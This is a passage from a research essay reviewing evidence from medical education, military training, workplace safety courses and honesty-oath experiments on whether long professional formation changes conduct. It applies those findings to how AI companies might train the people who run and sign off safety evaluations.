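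Reviews from 2025 largely agree. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* describes the hidden curriculum as unavoidable, powerful and capable of strengthening the doctor-patient relationship. *Student Perspectives on Professionalism* reports that the behaviour of senior clinicians, good and bad, often influenced students more than formal teaching did, and that students thought their schools gave professionalism too little weight in assessments. *Transforming Professionalism Education in Clerkships* cites several studies in which students' moral reasoning declined during medical school, especially in the clinical years, and suggests the hidden curriculum as a possible cause. Much of this evidence comes from students' accounts of their own experience, which are useful for learning what they notice but don't reliably measure how much they change.

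In an AI company, the hidden curriculum might be a launch party. The induction course says that accurate scores come first. Three weeks later the head of research publicly thanks the team that launched on time, and nobody mentions the evaluator who asked for another run. No one has contradicted the course, but every newcomer in the room has learned something about which of the two the company values. (Researchers who study industrial accidents call workers' shared view of such priorities the safety climate.)

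### The dispute over empathy

Questionnaires seemed to show that medical training reduces students' empathy. Hojat and colleagues (2009) gave students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia a twenty-item empathy scale when they arrived and again at the end of each year. Scores were steady for two years, fell in the third, when students began full-time work with patients, and had not recovered by graduation. If the training meant to form doctors makes them care less about patients, no AI lab should want to copy it.

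Colliver and colleagues (2010) re-examined eleven studies of empathy among trainees and thought that reports of a decline were greatly exaggerated. Ratings fell by an average of about 0.2 points on scales with five to nine points. Response rates were often low, so an apparent decline could reflect a change in who answered. Trainees also rated their own empathy, and their patients might have rated it differently.

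Later studies mostly support the sceptics. In *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024) found that clinical students at Leicester scored 1.82 points lower than pre-clinical students on an empathy scale that runs from 20 to 140. They compared different students in a single year, so the two groups may have differed slightly from the start. A 2020 review, *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students’ empathy*, includes a Portuguese study that followed 77 students and found no significant overall change.

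At the University of Navarre in Spain, students' empathy scores even rose. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, followed one class for six years after the school added a four-hour workshop and a written reflection to each of six clinical rotations. The result is encouraging for guided reflection, but only about a third of the 169 students supplied usable data, and the study had no comparison class.

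The scale itself may be the larger problem. *An exploration of changes in cognitive and emotional empathy among medical students* (Youssef, Nunes and colleagues, 2014) tested 669 students in Trinidad. Their scores on the scale correlated .48 with another self-rated questionnaire but hardly at all with a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. A lab that surveyed its researchers every year on how much they cared about safety would have the same difficulty. It might see the average fall by a point or two without learning whether anyone had stopped opening the logs.

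### Habits that follow doctors to their next job

Hospital and insurance records are better evidence because they show what doctors did after they finished training. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, involving 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programmes. The study ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had major complications, such as haemorrhage or infection, adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals. Among patients of doctors from the best fifth of programmes, 10.3% had a major complication, compared with 13.6% for the worst fifth. Programmes that did well on one complication generally did well on the others.

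Complications depend heavily on technical skill. Spending is closer to the conduct a lab worries about, because a doctor often decides for herself whether a patient needs another scan. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) used the 2011 claims of 2,851 family doctors and internists who treated almost 492,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. They classed the regions where the doctors had trained and where they now worked as low, average or high spending.

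| Region where doctors now worked | Doctors trained in low-spending regions | Doctors trained in high-spending regions | Extra yearly spending per patient by the high-trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High spending | 97 | 567 | $1,926 |
| Average spending | 253 | 210 | $897 |
| Low spending | 674 | 178 | $533 (not significant) |

Doctors who trained in higher-spending regions spent more than other doctors working in the same kind of place. After Chen and colleagues controlled for patients, communities and the doctors' own characteristics, the overall gap was $522 per patient, or 7%. The habit also seems to fade. George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) reports a gap of 29% in the first years after residency, smaller gaps for up to fifteen years, and no significant gap after sixteen to nineteen. But all the insurance claims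 come from one year, so the study compares older doctors with younger ones rather than following the same doctors over time. The gap may be smaller among older doctors because residencies in the early 1990s left weaker habits.

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed the same 2,714 internists, who had qualified in 2002 and then moved to a new region. It compared their initial exam results with their results about a decade later on questions where the least intensive treatment was correct. Among doctors with the same initial score, those who had moved to the regions with the most intensive care later scored around the 44th percentile, and those who had moved to the least intensive regions scored around the 53rd. Doctors who had stayed where they trained showed no such difference, presumably because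 the practice around them continued to reinforce their training.

These were exam questions, about sixteen per exam, and the doctors had every reason to give the answer the examiners wanted. The doctors also chose where to move, which could have affected the results. Still, if new surroundings can make a doctor less likely to choose the right answer on an exam, they may well have a larger effect on how she treats patients when she is busy. An AI company that hires people with excellent habits should not expect to rely on their previous training for long.

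### Training or admission

None of these studies assigned doctors to residencies at random. In the United States, hospitals and applicants rank each other, so the best programmes tend to get applicants who would have done well anywhere. As Asch remarks, a patient has no reason to care whether her doctor started out good or became good during training, but a lab has to care, because it should spend its money on recruitment in the first case and on mentors in the second.

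Asch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training from that of selection by adjusting for scores on medical licensing exams, which doctors typically take near the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the obstetricians, and the rankings hardly changed. This is evidence that training matters, but only as far as exam scores capture what makes a good obstetrician. Two doctors with the same score can differ in patience, and a good programme may pick the patient one at interview. In 2012, *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* found no other study that linked the place of training to the results of care years later, and reached no definite conclusion on whether some programmes produce better doctors.

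A study of caesarean rates by two of Asch's co-authors, Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson, suggests that training has a weaker effect. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* notes that they found twice as much variation within regions as between them. They also found that residency programmes explained no more than about 4% of the differences between doctors. Obstetricians can therefore make very different decisions even after four years in the same programme.

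Papadakis and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some of these differences exist before residency. They matched 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 undisciplined graduates from the same schools and years. Research staff who did not know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for criticism of their conduct. They found unprofessional behaviour in the files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After adjustment for grades, test scores and other factors, the odds of discipline were three times as high for students with such a record.

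Severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly missing clinics or failing to follow up on patients, had the strongest link to discipline, with odds 8.5 times as high. That figure is based on only 20 disciplined doctors and four controls, so the true value could plausibly be from about 2 to 40. Severe resistance to criticism and self-improvement was linked to roughly triple the odds. Low admission-test scores mattered much less than conduct.

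Supporters of selection can fairly cite this study as evidence. The disciplined doctors had completed the whole process of formation, including supervised training and licensing. They were 44 on average when disciplined, and some were still doing roughly what their teachers had complained about at 25. But a bad student record would be a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude. If 0.3% of all doctors face discipline in a year, the figure would be about six in 1,000 for those with a bad student record and two in 1,000 for the rest, so a school that expelled everyone with such a record would be wrong about nearly all of them. Most of the disciplined doctors had no such record. Papadakis and colleagues think that doctors' professionalism probably improves with training and experience.

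The study also provides little evidence about how medical schools teach professionalism now, because more than half of the disciplined doctors graduated in the 1970s. LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, notes that most schools did not mention professionalism in their curricula a few decades ago. A lab should also be careful about treating argumentativeness as a warning sign. It counted in the files as evidence that a student could not improve, but a researcher who argues with her supervisor about a score may be the only person who has read the log.

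Medicine therefore gives decent evidence that long training forms habits that people keep when they change employers, and that these habits weaken in surroundings that don't support them. It gives much less evidence about courage, because none of these studies measured whether a doctor would report an error that nobody else knew about if reporting it would harm her.

### What a lab could copy

AI researchers do not need a licence. A company can hire anyone to run a safety evaluation, with no common exam or curriculum required, and no professional board can bar a researcher who falsifies the result. Her employer can dismiss her, but a rival can hire her the following week. Many researchers have a doctorate, which involves several years of supervised work and is probably the closest thing the field has to a residency. But a doctorate trains people for academic science, where the hidden curriculum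 rewards publication, and standards for checking results vary between supervisors.

Graded responsibility is the easiest part of medical training to borrow. A new evaluator would first shadow a senior colleague, then run evaluations under review. She would sign them off by herself only after she had found the faults her supervisor had planted in several old runs. Some people would reach that point in a month and others in six months.

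Labs could also copy the meetings where hospital doctors review cases that ended badly. Once a month, a team would examine an evaluation that had misled someone and work out who could have noticed the problem and when. The most senior person should present a mistake of her own first, because newcomers will learn more from how her colleagues treat her than from the case. A newcomer who spends her first year with two teams could compare two sets of senior colleagues, which gives some protection against a bad role model.

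The hidden curriculum is harder to address, since the people who teach it mostly don't know they are teaching it. *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism* (Lehmann, 2018), a position paper from the American College of Physicians, sets out strategies for bringing it into the open. A lab could start by asking every researcher, three months after she joins, to describe something she has seen a colleague praised for and something that got a colleague into trouble. Someone outside her team would collect the answers and compare them with the induction slides. The question has to come early because, by the end of her first year, she may no longer notice the difference between what the slides teach and what her colleagues reward.

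Medicine's rites would probably transfer badly to AI companies. A white coat means something because doctors wear it whoever employs them. A ceremony that one AI company held for its own staff would be closer to the company sweatshirts that made no detectable difference at Wipro.

Labs would have to act together to create standards that, like medicine's, no single employer controls. Several companies could agree that only people with a shared credential may sign off the safety evaluations in a launch report, and let an outside body set the exam and withdraw the credential from anyone who knowingly signs a false score. The exam would need constant revision, because evaluation methods change much faster than obstetrics does. Companies short of evaluators would be tempted to ignore the scheme unless a law or an auditor required them to follow it. But the researcher with the faulty log could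 then tell forty colleagues that she isn't allowed to sign the report as it stands. That would be easier to say in her sixth week than that she would rather not sign it.

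## How the military forms recruits, and what the methods achieve

For weeks, military recruits eat, sleep and train beside the same people, and their instructors decide how they spend almost every hour. Unlike medical students, they usually can't go home after a bad day and complain to someone who has never met their supervisor. Supporters of long formation look to the armed forces because this training reaches so much of a person's life, and because armies need its effects to hold under pressure much worse than that of a launch date.

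### From civilian to cadet

The sociologist Sanford Dornbusch studied the US Coast Guard Academy in *The Military Academy as an Assimilating Institution* (1955). Assimilation here means that newcomers from different backgrounds come to share one identity. Academies and basic training both do this in much the same four steps.

The military starts by isolating recruits, who move onto the base and lose most contact with friends and family. Instructors can then replace those influences with the institution's own ideas. New Coast Guard cadets, for example, have to memorize the academy's mission statement within days of arriving.

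Recruits next lose their former status, the divestiture that Van Maanen and Schein described. Everyone wears the same uniform and starts at the bottom, whatever they were before. A study of hazing at the US Naval Academy, which Nuwer excerpts on his website, suggests that being a "plebe", or first-year student, mattered more than being a man or a woman, although the sexes still disagreed on some questions about hazing.

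Recruits then go through hardship together. Those who are exhausted and frightened of the same instructor have good reason to rely on one another. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepts in *DOD and Coast Guard* (2016) that initiations and rites of passage can instil loyalty and group spirit. Hardship also selects among recruits, because some leave.

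Finally, recruits get a new identity and the rewards that come with it, such as rank, privileges and the respect of people they have learned to admire. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) describes boot camp as breaking down a person's civilian status and building up a military one, rewarding those who meet the new expectations and punishing those who don't.

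In Kelman's terms, the sequence begins with compliance, because the instructors control everything the recruit needs, and is meant to lead to identification with the unit. None of the four steps requires her to understand how a rule serves her own values. Good instructors may explain this, but the method can produce a loyal soldier without the explanation.

### Young Germans before and after service

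Soldiers differ from civilians partly because different people become soldiers. Germany was a good place to study the effect of training separately, because until 2011 it required young men to serve but let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead. Jackson and colleagues measured the personalities of young men in their last years of school, and again after some had done military service and others civilian service.

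Future soldiers were already 0.29 standard deviations less agreeable, meaning less warm and considerate towards others, than the men who chose civilian service. They were also slightly less anxious and less open to new experiences.

To estimate the effect of service itself, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had started with similar personalities. Service lasted nine months, including three of training. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that both groups had become more agreeable two years after the first survey, the soldiers by 0.21 standard deviations and the civilians by 0.32. The gap of 0.11 is less than half the difference that existed before service. Some of the men answered two more surveys, which extended the study to six years, and the soldiers had still not caught up. Jackson and colleagues report that the difference lasted five years after training.

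The army apparently had no special effect on the other traits. Soldiers and civilians both became more conscientious and less anxious, as young adults tend to do. A sergeant who sees a careless 19-year-old become a reliable 21-year-old may be crediting the army with a change that comes from growing older. Even the difference in agreeableness might be partly due to civilian service, which often meant looking after patients or elderly people.

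*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) looked for the same pattern among 129 men from a national survey, whose schooling varied more. The men who chose the army were again less agreeable beforehand, by 0.33 standard deviations, but agreeableness did not change significantly in either group. With 55 soldiers and three questions per trait, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.11.

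Swiss evidence is more favourable to military training. *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians over 54 weeks. During 18 weeks of basic training, the soldiers gained more than the civilians in conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem. Afterwards the two groups changed at similar rates, so there was no sign that the soldiers were losing their gains. But the number of respondents fell from 1,632 to 288, which makes the later results much less certain.

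Hardship alone seems to do little for character. *Study on deployed soldiers indicates that personalities are surprisingly stable* (Dolan, 2020) reports research in which deployment brought most soldiers no lasting improvement.

A lab that hopes to make its researchers more careful through an intense first few months should therefore expect modest changes at best. Personality is also only loosely related to safety commitment. For example, a very conscientious researcher might deliver a well-formatted launch report on time but include the wrong score.

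### A ninety-minute lesson in Iraq

Rules about treating civilians in war are a closer parallel, because a soldier may have to follow them when she is angry and afraid, with nobody outside her unit watching. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers in Iraq, only 44% said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, and a year later the figure was 41%. A divisional commander then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command.

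In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) studied the results of an ethics lesson in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The lesson took 60 to 90 minutes and used short clips from war films to start discussions. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers searching a village just after a fight. The group then discussed stress, excessive force, and warning signs such as cursing at villagers or killing animals. Other clips led to discussions of looting, wounded enemies, the rules for opening fire, and reporting a colleague.

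The soldiers' own leaders taught the training. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until it reached small groups that served together. All the leaders used the same script but could add whatever their unit was facing that week. In earlier focus groups, soldiers had said that they got little from typical PowerPoint briefings and wanted to hear how their leaders would handle such dilemmas.

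The researchers compared anonymous surveys of random samples from the brigade, one taken before the training and the other three to four months after it.

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% (not significant) |
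| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met an ethical situation and did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are large changes for a ninety-minute lesson. The first four rows cover conduct, which most studies of onboarding do not, while the last two cover only intentions. Even after the lesson, more than a third of soldiers did not agree that they would report a colleague for injuring or killing an innocent person. The number who said they had stopped a colleague from mistreating someone fell from 20 to 12, but the number who had seen any mistreatment also fell, from 34 to 12. There were too few cases to tell whether soldiers had become more willing to step in.

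The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Every brigade in the division received the training, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Warner and colleagues reply that soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq generally reported more misconduct and less willingness to report it, which should have made the results of the second survey worse.

The fighting may also have changed. About half of the soldiers in each survey reported an attack or ambush during the deployment, although the second group had been in Iraq about seven months longer. The share who had fired their weapons rose only from 19% to 26%. These figures suggest the later months may have been quieter. Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a quieter period could have reduced misconduct even without the lesson.

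Soldiers also reported their own behaviour a few months after their leaders had told them what good behaviour was, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. Anonymity and the delay reduce that problem but don't remove it. The lesson most likely helped, though the study can't establish by how much. If so, Warner and colleagues are probably right to credit the leaders more than the films. A soldier learned what the person who gave her orders would expect on the next patrol, which is useful whether she acts out of compliance, identification or her own concern for civilians.

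### Training that existed on paper

According to the brigade's logs, every soldier completed the lesson, and 96% said in the anonymous survey that they had. Forgetfulness could explain the small difference, but records elsewhere in the US Army were much less accurate.

For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), two retired officers working at the US Army War College, spoke to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Wong had calculated in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could finish all their required training and administrative tasks.

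Officers began these conversations by insisting that they never filed false reports, but after about twenty minutes many conceded that they did. One captain said a squad of nine would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone got a certificate. Another said his company had completed its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls.

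The army taught lying without anyone in its leadership intending to. Each headquarters added courses it thought important, and nobody with authority over the whole list removed enough of the old ones. Commanders then had to certify that their units had done everything. Someone who honestly reported 85% would stand out among colleagues reporting 100%, at a time when the army was shrinking and everyone was competing to stay. The people receiving the reports often knew they were wrong because they had once written similar ones.

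Newcomers learned this quickly. One captain recalled walking into an office as a new platoon leader and finding his sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. The sergeant explained that it was "mandatory training". The new officer had learned from an experienced colleague that a signed record didn't have to be true.

Wong and Gerras call the longer-term result ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time she signs for a counselling session that never took place, but see the fiftieth form as just paperwork. Phrases such as "checking the box" contribute to this fading. So does distance, since ticking a box on a screen is easier than telling a superior the same lie in person. These officers still held their values. In a separate survey of more than 20,000 army members, 93% said the army's values, which include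 honour and integrity, matched their own.

The monograph does not estimate how often officers lie. Wong and Gerras did not interview a random sample, and their quotations may overrepresent the most striking stories. But officers had little to gain from admitting that they lied, and the inspectors' findings make the basic problem hard to dispute, because units that can't finish their training can't truthfully report that they have. A War College study had already found inaccurate reporting throughout the army in 1970.

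The Iraq lesson added to the list of mandatory requirements. It may have worked partly because a general had made it a priority and leaders gave it their own time. If every headquarters had copied the format for its preferred topic, people would probably have completed the tenth lesson just to get the certificate.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a launch checklist. Suppose the checklist requires the researcher with the faulty log to certify that she has read all 2,000 answers in the evaluation. At two minutes each, that would take about 67 hours, and the launch is in two days. Her colleagues all tick the box, so she does too, and the company now has a false signed statement that she read every answer.

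The lab would do better to ask her to read 100 answers chosen at random and to record that she read 100. This takes less than three and a half hours. If the wrong setting had cut short 5% of the answers, the chance of finding at least one of them in her sample would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

She would still have to recognize why a shortened answer mattered. But she could sign the form honestly, and her manager would know what the signature meant.

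### The Navy's reactor operators

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme resembles an AI lab more than boot camp does. It trains the people who run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, where a small unreported fault can have serious consequences. The programme interviews officer candidates before accepting them. Trainees must then qualify for their posts, partly by oral examination, and requalify repeatedly during their careers.

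Oral examinations can help prevent false certificates because an examiner who hears a memorized answer can ask what would happen if a particular gauge were wrong, and keep asking until the candidate either explains it or admits that she doesn't know. Requalification catches people whose knowledge has faded, and it shows experienced staff that seniority does not excuse them from being checked.

The programme's safety record, which its admirers cite, couldn't show how much the induction contributed even if it were perfect, because the Navy also selects the candidates, controls the design of the reactors, writes detailed procedures and inspects the crews. Separating these influences would require comparing ships with the same reactors and inspections but different training, which no navy would do.

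The programme has also had trouble with cheating. Wong and Gerras recount that in 2014 the Navy suspended 30 senior enlisted instructors who trained sailors to operate reactors, after a sailor told his superiors that he had been offered the answers to a written test. In the Air Force, nearly half of the nuclear missile launch officers at one base had taken part in or known about cheating on an exam about the launch systems. Careful selection and frequent testing evidently don't prevent cheating, and a written test with fixed answers makes it easy. The sailor who reported the offer is a more encouraging example, though one person's honesty is little evidence of what the programme had taught him.

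### What an AI company could borrow

Hazing is the easiest military practice to rule out. The U.S. Coast Guard said in an instruction to its personnel that hazing serves no useful purpose, inhibits performance and debases personal dignity. RAND, a research organization that advised the Pentagon on prevention, notes that extreme cases of alleged hazing led to the deaths of several service members. Under U.S. law, a cadet dismissed from the Coast Guard Academy for hazing or bullying cannot become a regular Coast Guard officer until two years after their class graduates.

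Milder forms of isolation and humiliation would also be wrong in a company. Armies justify harsh training partly by the need to prepare people to act together under fire, and an AI company has no comparable need. An employee may put up with treatment she objects to because her visa or unvested shares depend on the job, so her agreement would do little to justify the treatment.

These methods would be bad for safety as well. Cutting a new researcher off from friends at universities and other labs would remove the people most likely to tell her that one of her employer's practices is strange. Stripping away her former status would be worse, because her confidence that the answer-length setting matters comes from her years of learning to run experiments. If a lab teaches her to distrust that experience until she has earned a place in the group, she may well keep quiet in her sixth week.

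The Iraq lesson would transfer much better. A team leader could spend an hour with six or seven people discussing a real evaluation that went wrong, and say plainly what she would want them to do if they found a similar fault two days before a launch. Her own manager should have the same discussion with her first. Otherwise she might promise the team a delay she has no power to grant.

Oral qualification would suit evaluators too. An examiner from another team could hand the new researcher an unfamiliar log and ask what would have to be true for the score to be wrong. She should pass if she finds the important weaknesses and says clearly what she can't determine, even if she disagrees with the examiner about how serious the weaknesses are. Failing people for disagreeing would teach them to give the expected answer. The lab could repeat the examination whenever it changed its evaluation software,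 and have senior staff take it too.

All of this takes time, so the lab should drop an old requirement whenever it adds a new one. It also has to let people report that they haven't finished. If a team leader says that 85% of her staff have completed a course, the head of research should ask what stopped the others before asking when they will finish.

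## Whether training changes conduct or only what people say

A company can learn from an accurate completion record who took a course, but not whether any of them now work differently. The four views differ on what it would find if it checked. Supporters of a common programme expect trained researchers to report more faults, at least of the kinds the course covered. People who want newcomers to reason for themselves expect little from lectures and more from guided reflection, especially when a fault is new. Those who favour selection think almost anyone can learn the right answers, but that careless people will stay careless. Admirers of medical and military training believe training can change conduct, but that it takes longer than a fortnight.

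Training can work on one measure and fail on another. The researcher with the faulty log might know that a cap on answer length can spoil a score, agree in a survey that people should report such problems, and choose to report one in a written exercise. Two days before a launch, she could still close the file without reporting the problem. There is less good evidence about conduct than about knowledge, because a quiz takes ten minutes and finding out what people do at work can take a year.

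### Workers learn more than they volunteer

Much of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, where employers were training staff to avoid injuries long before AI companies existed. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants and sorted the training by how much learners had to do. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging methods. Feedback and programmed instruction, which takes learners through material in small steps, were in the middle. The most engaging were hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task properly and then try it themselves.

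Workers trained with more engaging methods learned more and had fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. All three kinds of training improved their behaviour. The studies were quasi-experiments, so some of the benefit may have come from other things that safety-conscious employers did. The advantage of practice is still plausible, because a newcomer who has searched an old log for a wrong setting has already practised a task she will need to do later.

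A newer meta-analysis, *The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), drew on 100 samples from 90 reports. Training improved every outcome, but it raised safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations and safety participation by only 0.25. If both follow bell curves, the average trained worker scores higher than about 81% of untrained workers on knowledge, but higher than only about 60% on participation.

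In this field, participation usually means voluntary acts, such as raising a concern or helping a colleague work safely. "Safety compliance", a separate outcome, means following required procedures for whatever reason, so it is broader than Kelman's compliance. Participation is therefore the closest of these outcomes to a safety commitment, and training improved it the least. The gain of 0.25 may still be worth the price of a course. But a lab that tested its newcomers only on knowledge would probably greatly overestimate what its induction had achieved.

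### Ethics courses and their measures

Factory safety training mostly teaches people to protect themselves and the colleagues beside them. Ethics courses are a closer comparison for AI researchers, who would have to give something up to protect strangers.

An early review, *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, found that 25 programmes had a minimal effect on people's ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) reported more encouraging results, especially for focused, workshop-based training for professionals, but also found considerable problems with many of the evaluators' measures. Courses may have got better between the two reviews, or evaluators may have picked outcomes that are easier to improve.

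For scientists, the way a course is taught seems to matter. Researchers who combined 66 studies of 106 ethics courses, with 10,069 participants, found that courses mixing online and face-to-face teaching did best. Face-to-face sessions suited lessons on how to think through a problem, while online teaching worked best when it covered only the rules. A lab could reasonably put the rules on copying model weights into an online module and save its senior evaluators' time for cases people might disagree about, such as whether a doubtful score justifies a three-day delay.

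Attitudes are the easiest of these outcomes to measure and probably the least useful. Nearly everyone already says that ethics matters, so a course can do little to improve the answer. People who have just spent a day in a workshop also know what the organizers hope to hear.

### Eleven dilemmas for software developers

Written dilemmas are harder to answer with a platitude because each choice means giving something up. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, used them to test the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The society, which intends the code to guide ethical decisions, had just revised it for the first time since 1992.

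Sixty-three students and 105 professional developers imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven dilemmas, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

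Seeing the code made no significant difference to any of the eleven choices, for students or professionals. Inattention doesn't explain this, at least among the students. Website records showed that all but two of the students shown the code had either opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the project description, and excluding those two did not change the result.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and reduced its pollution only then. A safety score that looks good only because of how the test was set up is a closely similar problem. The table shows how many people said they would write the software.

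| | Saw the ACM code | Heard only about "strong ethical standards" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Of 105 professionals, two in five were willing to help cheat a regulator, though 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organization. An employer that surveyed only their attitudes would have missed this willingness to help cheat.

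The experiment is somewhat weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues compared a detailed code with a vague statement rather than with no statement at all. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report, both students and professionals who had seen the code chose the same one of the two answers about 12 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. Neither gap was statistically significant, but samples this small would usually miss a real gap of that size. In other fields, several earlier experiments found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

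A side result may be more useful for designing an induction. When asked afterwards whether they recognized any of the dilemmas from the news, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen story. None of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Students who remember corporate scandals may already be more scrupulous, so the story may have had no effect. A lab could test this easily by giving half its newcomers its code of conduct and the other half an account of an evaluation that misled people, then setting both groups the same dilemmas.

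All these answers describe what people intend to do. At Volkswagen, some engineers raised objections with their managers but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A questionnaire with two options and an "unsure" box could hardly have predicted that behavior.

### Promising to report honestly

Researchers can observe actual lies in a game played for money. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes an unusually large one, run by Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues. More than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States earned money from online tasks and then reported their earnings, which the researchers taxed at 35%. Participants could underreport their earnings without penalty, and about a quarter did. Most participants took one of 21 honesty oaths during the game, while a control group took none.

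Eleven of the oaths had no detectable effect. These generally appealed to good character or a vague idea of social responsibility, such as "I am an honest person". The most successful oath committed people to a specific act, honestly reporting their final income from that task, and cut the share of tax lost to under-reporting from 21% to 11.6%. Typing this oath out worked better than ticking a box. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) adds that the oaths raised the proportion of income people declared by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and that the second-best oath stated that misreporting was forbidden.

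The oaths that failed resemble what companies ask newcomers to affirm in their first week. A researcher who declares that she cares about the safe development of AI has made a promise about her character, and she can keep believing it without opening the log. Following the wording that worked, the person running the evaluation could type "I checked whether any setting cut the answers short" on the launch report itself. A safety score reported two days before a launch is difficult to verify, and Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, told IESE Business School that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information of that kind.

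Smaller experiments mostly point the same way. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41% when players had the chance to sign a truth-telling oath. That drop could easily be chance (p = 0.070 on a one-sided test), but the proportion of players who were honest throughout more than tripled, which is much less likely to be chance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven studies in which an oath reduced dishonesty but a commitment to another person did not. This counts slightly against relying on loyalty to a mentor, though a partner in an economic game is very different from someone a newcomer has worked beside for six months.

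These studies don't show that a pledge on a researcher's first day would affect what she does in her second year. In six of the seven, participants saw the oath right before the game. The oath may work by reminding people of a rule when they could gain by breaking it, and if so, it will stop working once they are no longer thinking about the rule. Zickfeld and colleagues varied the timing and found oaths slightly but not significantly more effective just before the report than before the tasks. But the two moments were only one online session apart, so we can't infer from the small difference how well an oath would work after eighteen months.

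A first-day pledge is also hard to word. The best oath named one act that the experimenters knew was coming, but nobody drafting a pledge for new researchers can list the faults they will meet later. A pledge general enough to cover them all starts to resemble the eleven oaths that failed. The players also had no colleagues waiting for their answer and no manager about to review them. The practical conclusion for a company is to ask for specific promises when people sign specific reports, and to judge its onboarding by something else.

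### Behaviour at work

Evidence from real workplaces, where people have colleagues and deadlines, is moderately encouraging about behaviour. Safety+Health's *How effective is OHS training on worker behavior, health?* describes a review by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and Canada's Institute for Work & Health of 22 studies, which concluded that training improves what workers do but found inconsistent results for injuries and health. Another synthesis, of 28 studies published from 2007 to 2014, found strong support for effects on attitudes and beliefs, somewhat less for knowledge, medium support for behaviour and little for health.

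The American and Canadian reviewers also found too few studies to decide whether a single highly engaging session works better than a less engaging one. Burke and colleagues were more confident about engagement, but they had over four times as many studies and were comparing whole training methods. We think a lab should still prefer practice to lectures, but should be less sure that one engaging session is enough.

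Training may change behaviour even when a study finds only a weak effect on injuries. Injuries are fairly rare and depend on machinery and luck as well as on care, so a small study can miss a real improvement. The problem is worse for AI labs, which cannot judge their onboarding by counting disasters and will have to count something more frequent, such as faults that people find and report.

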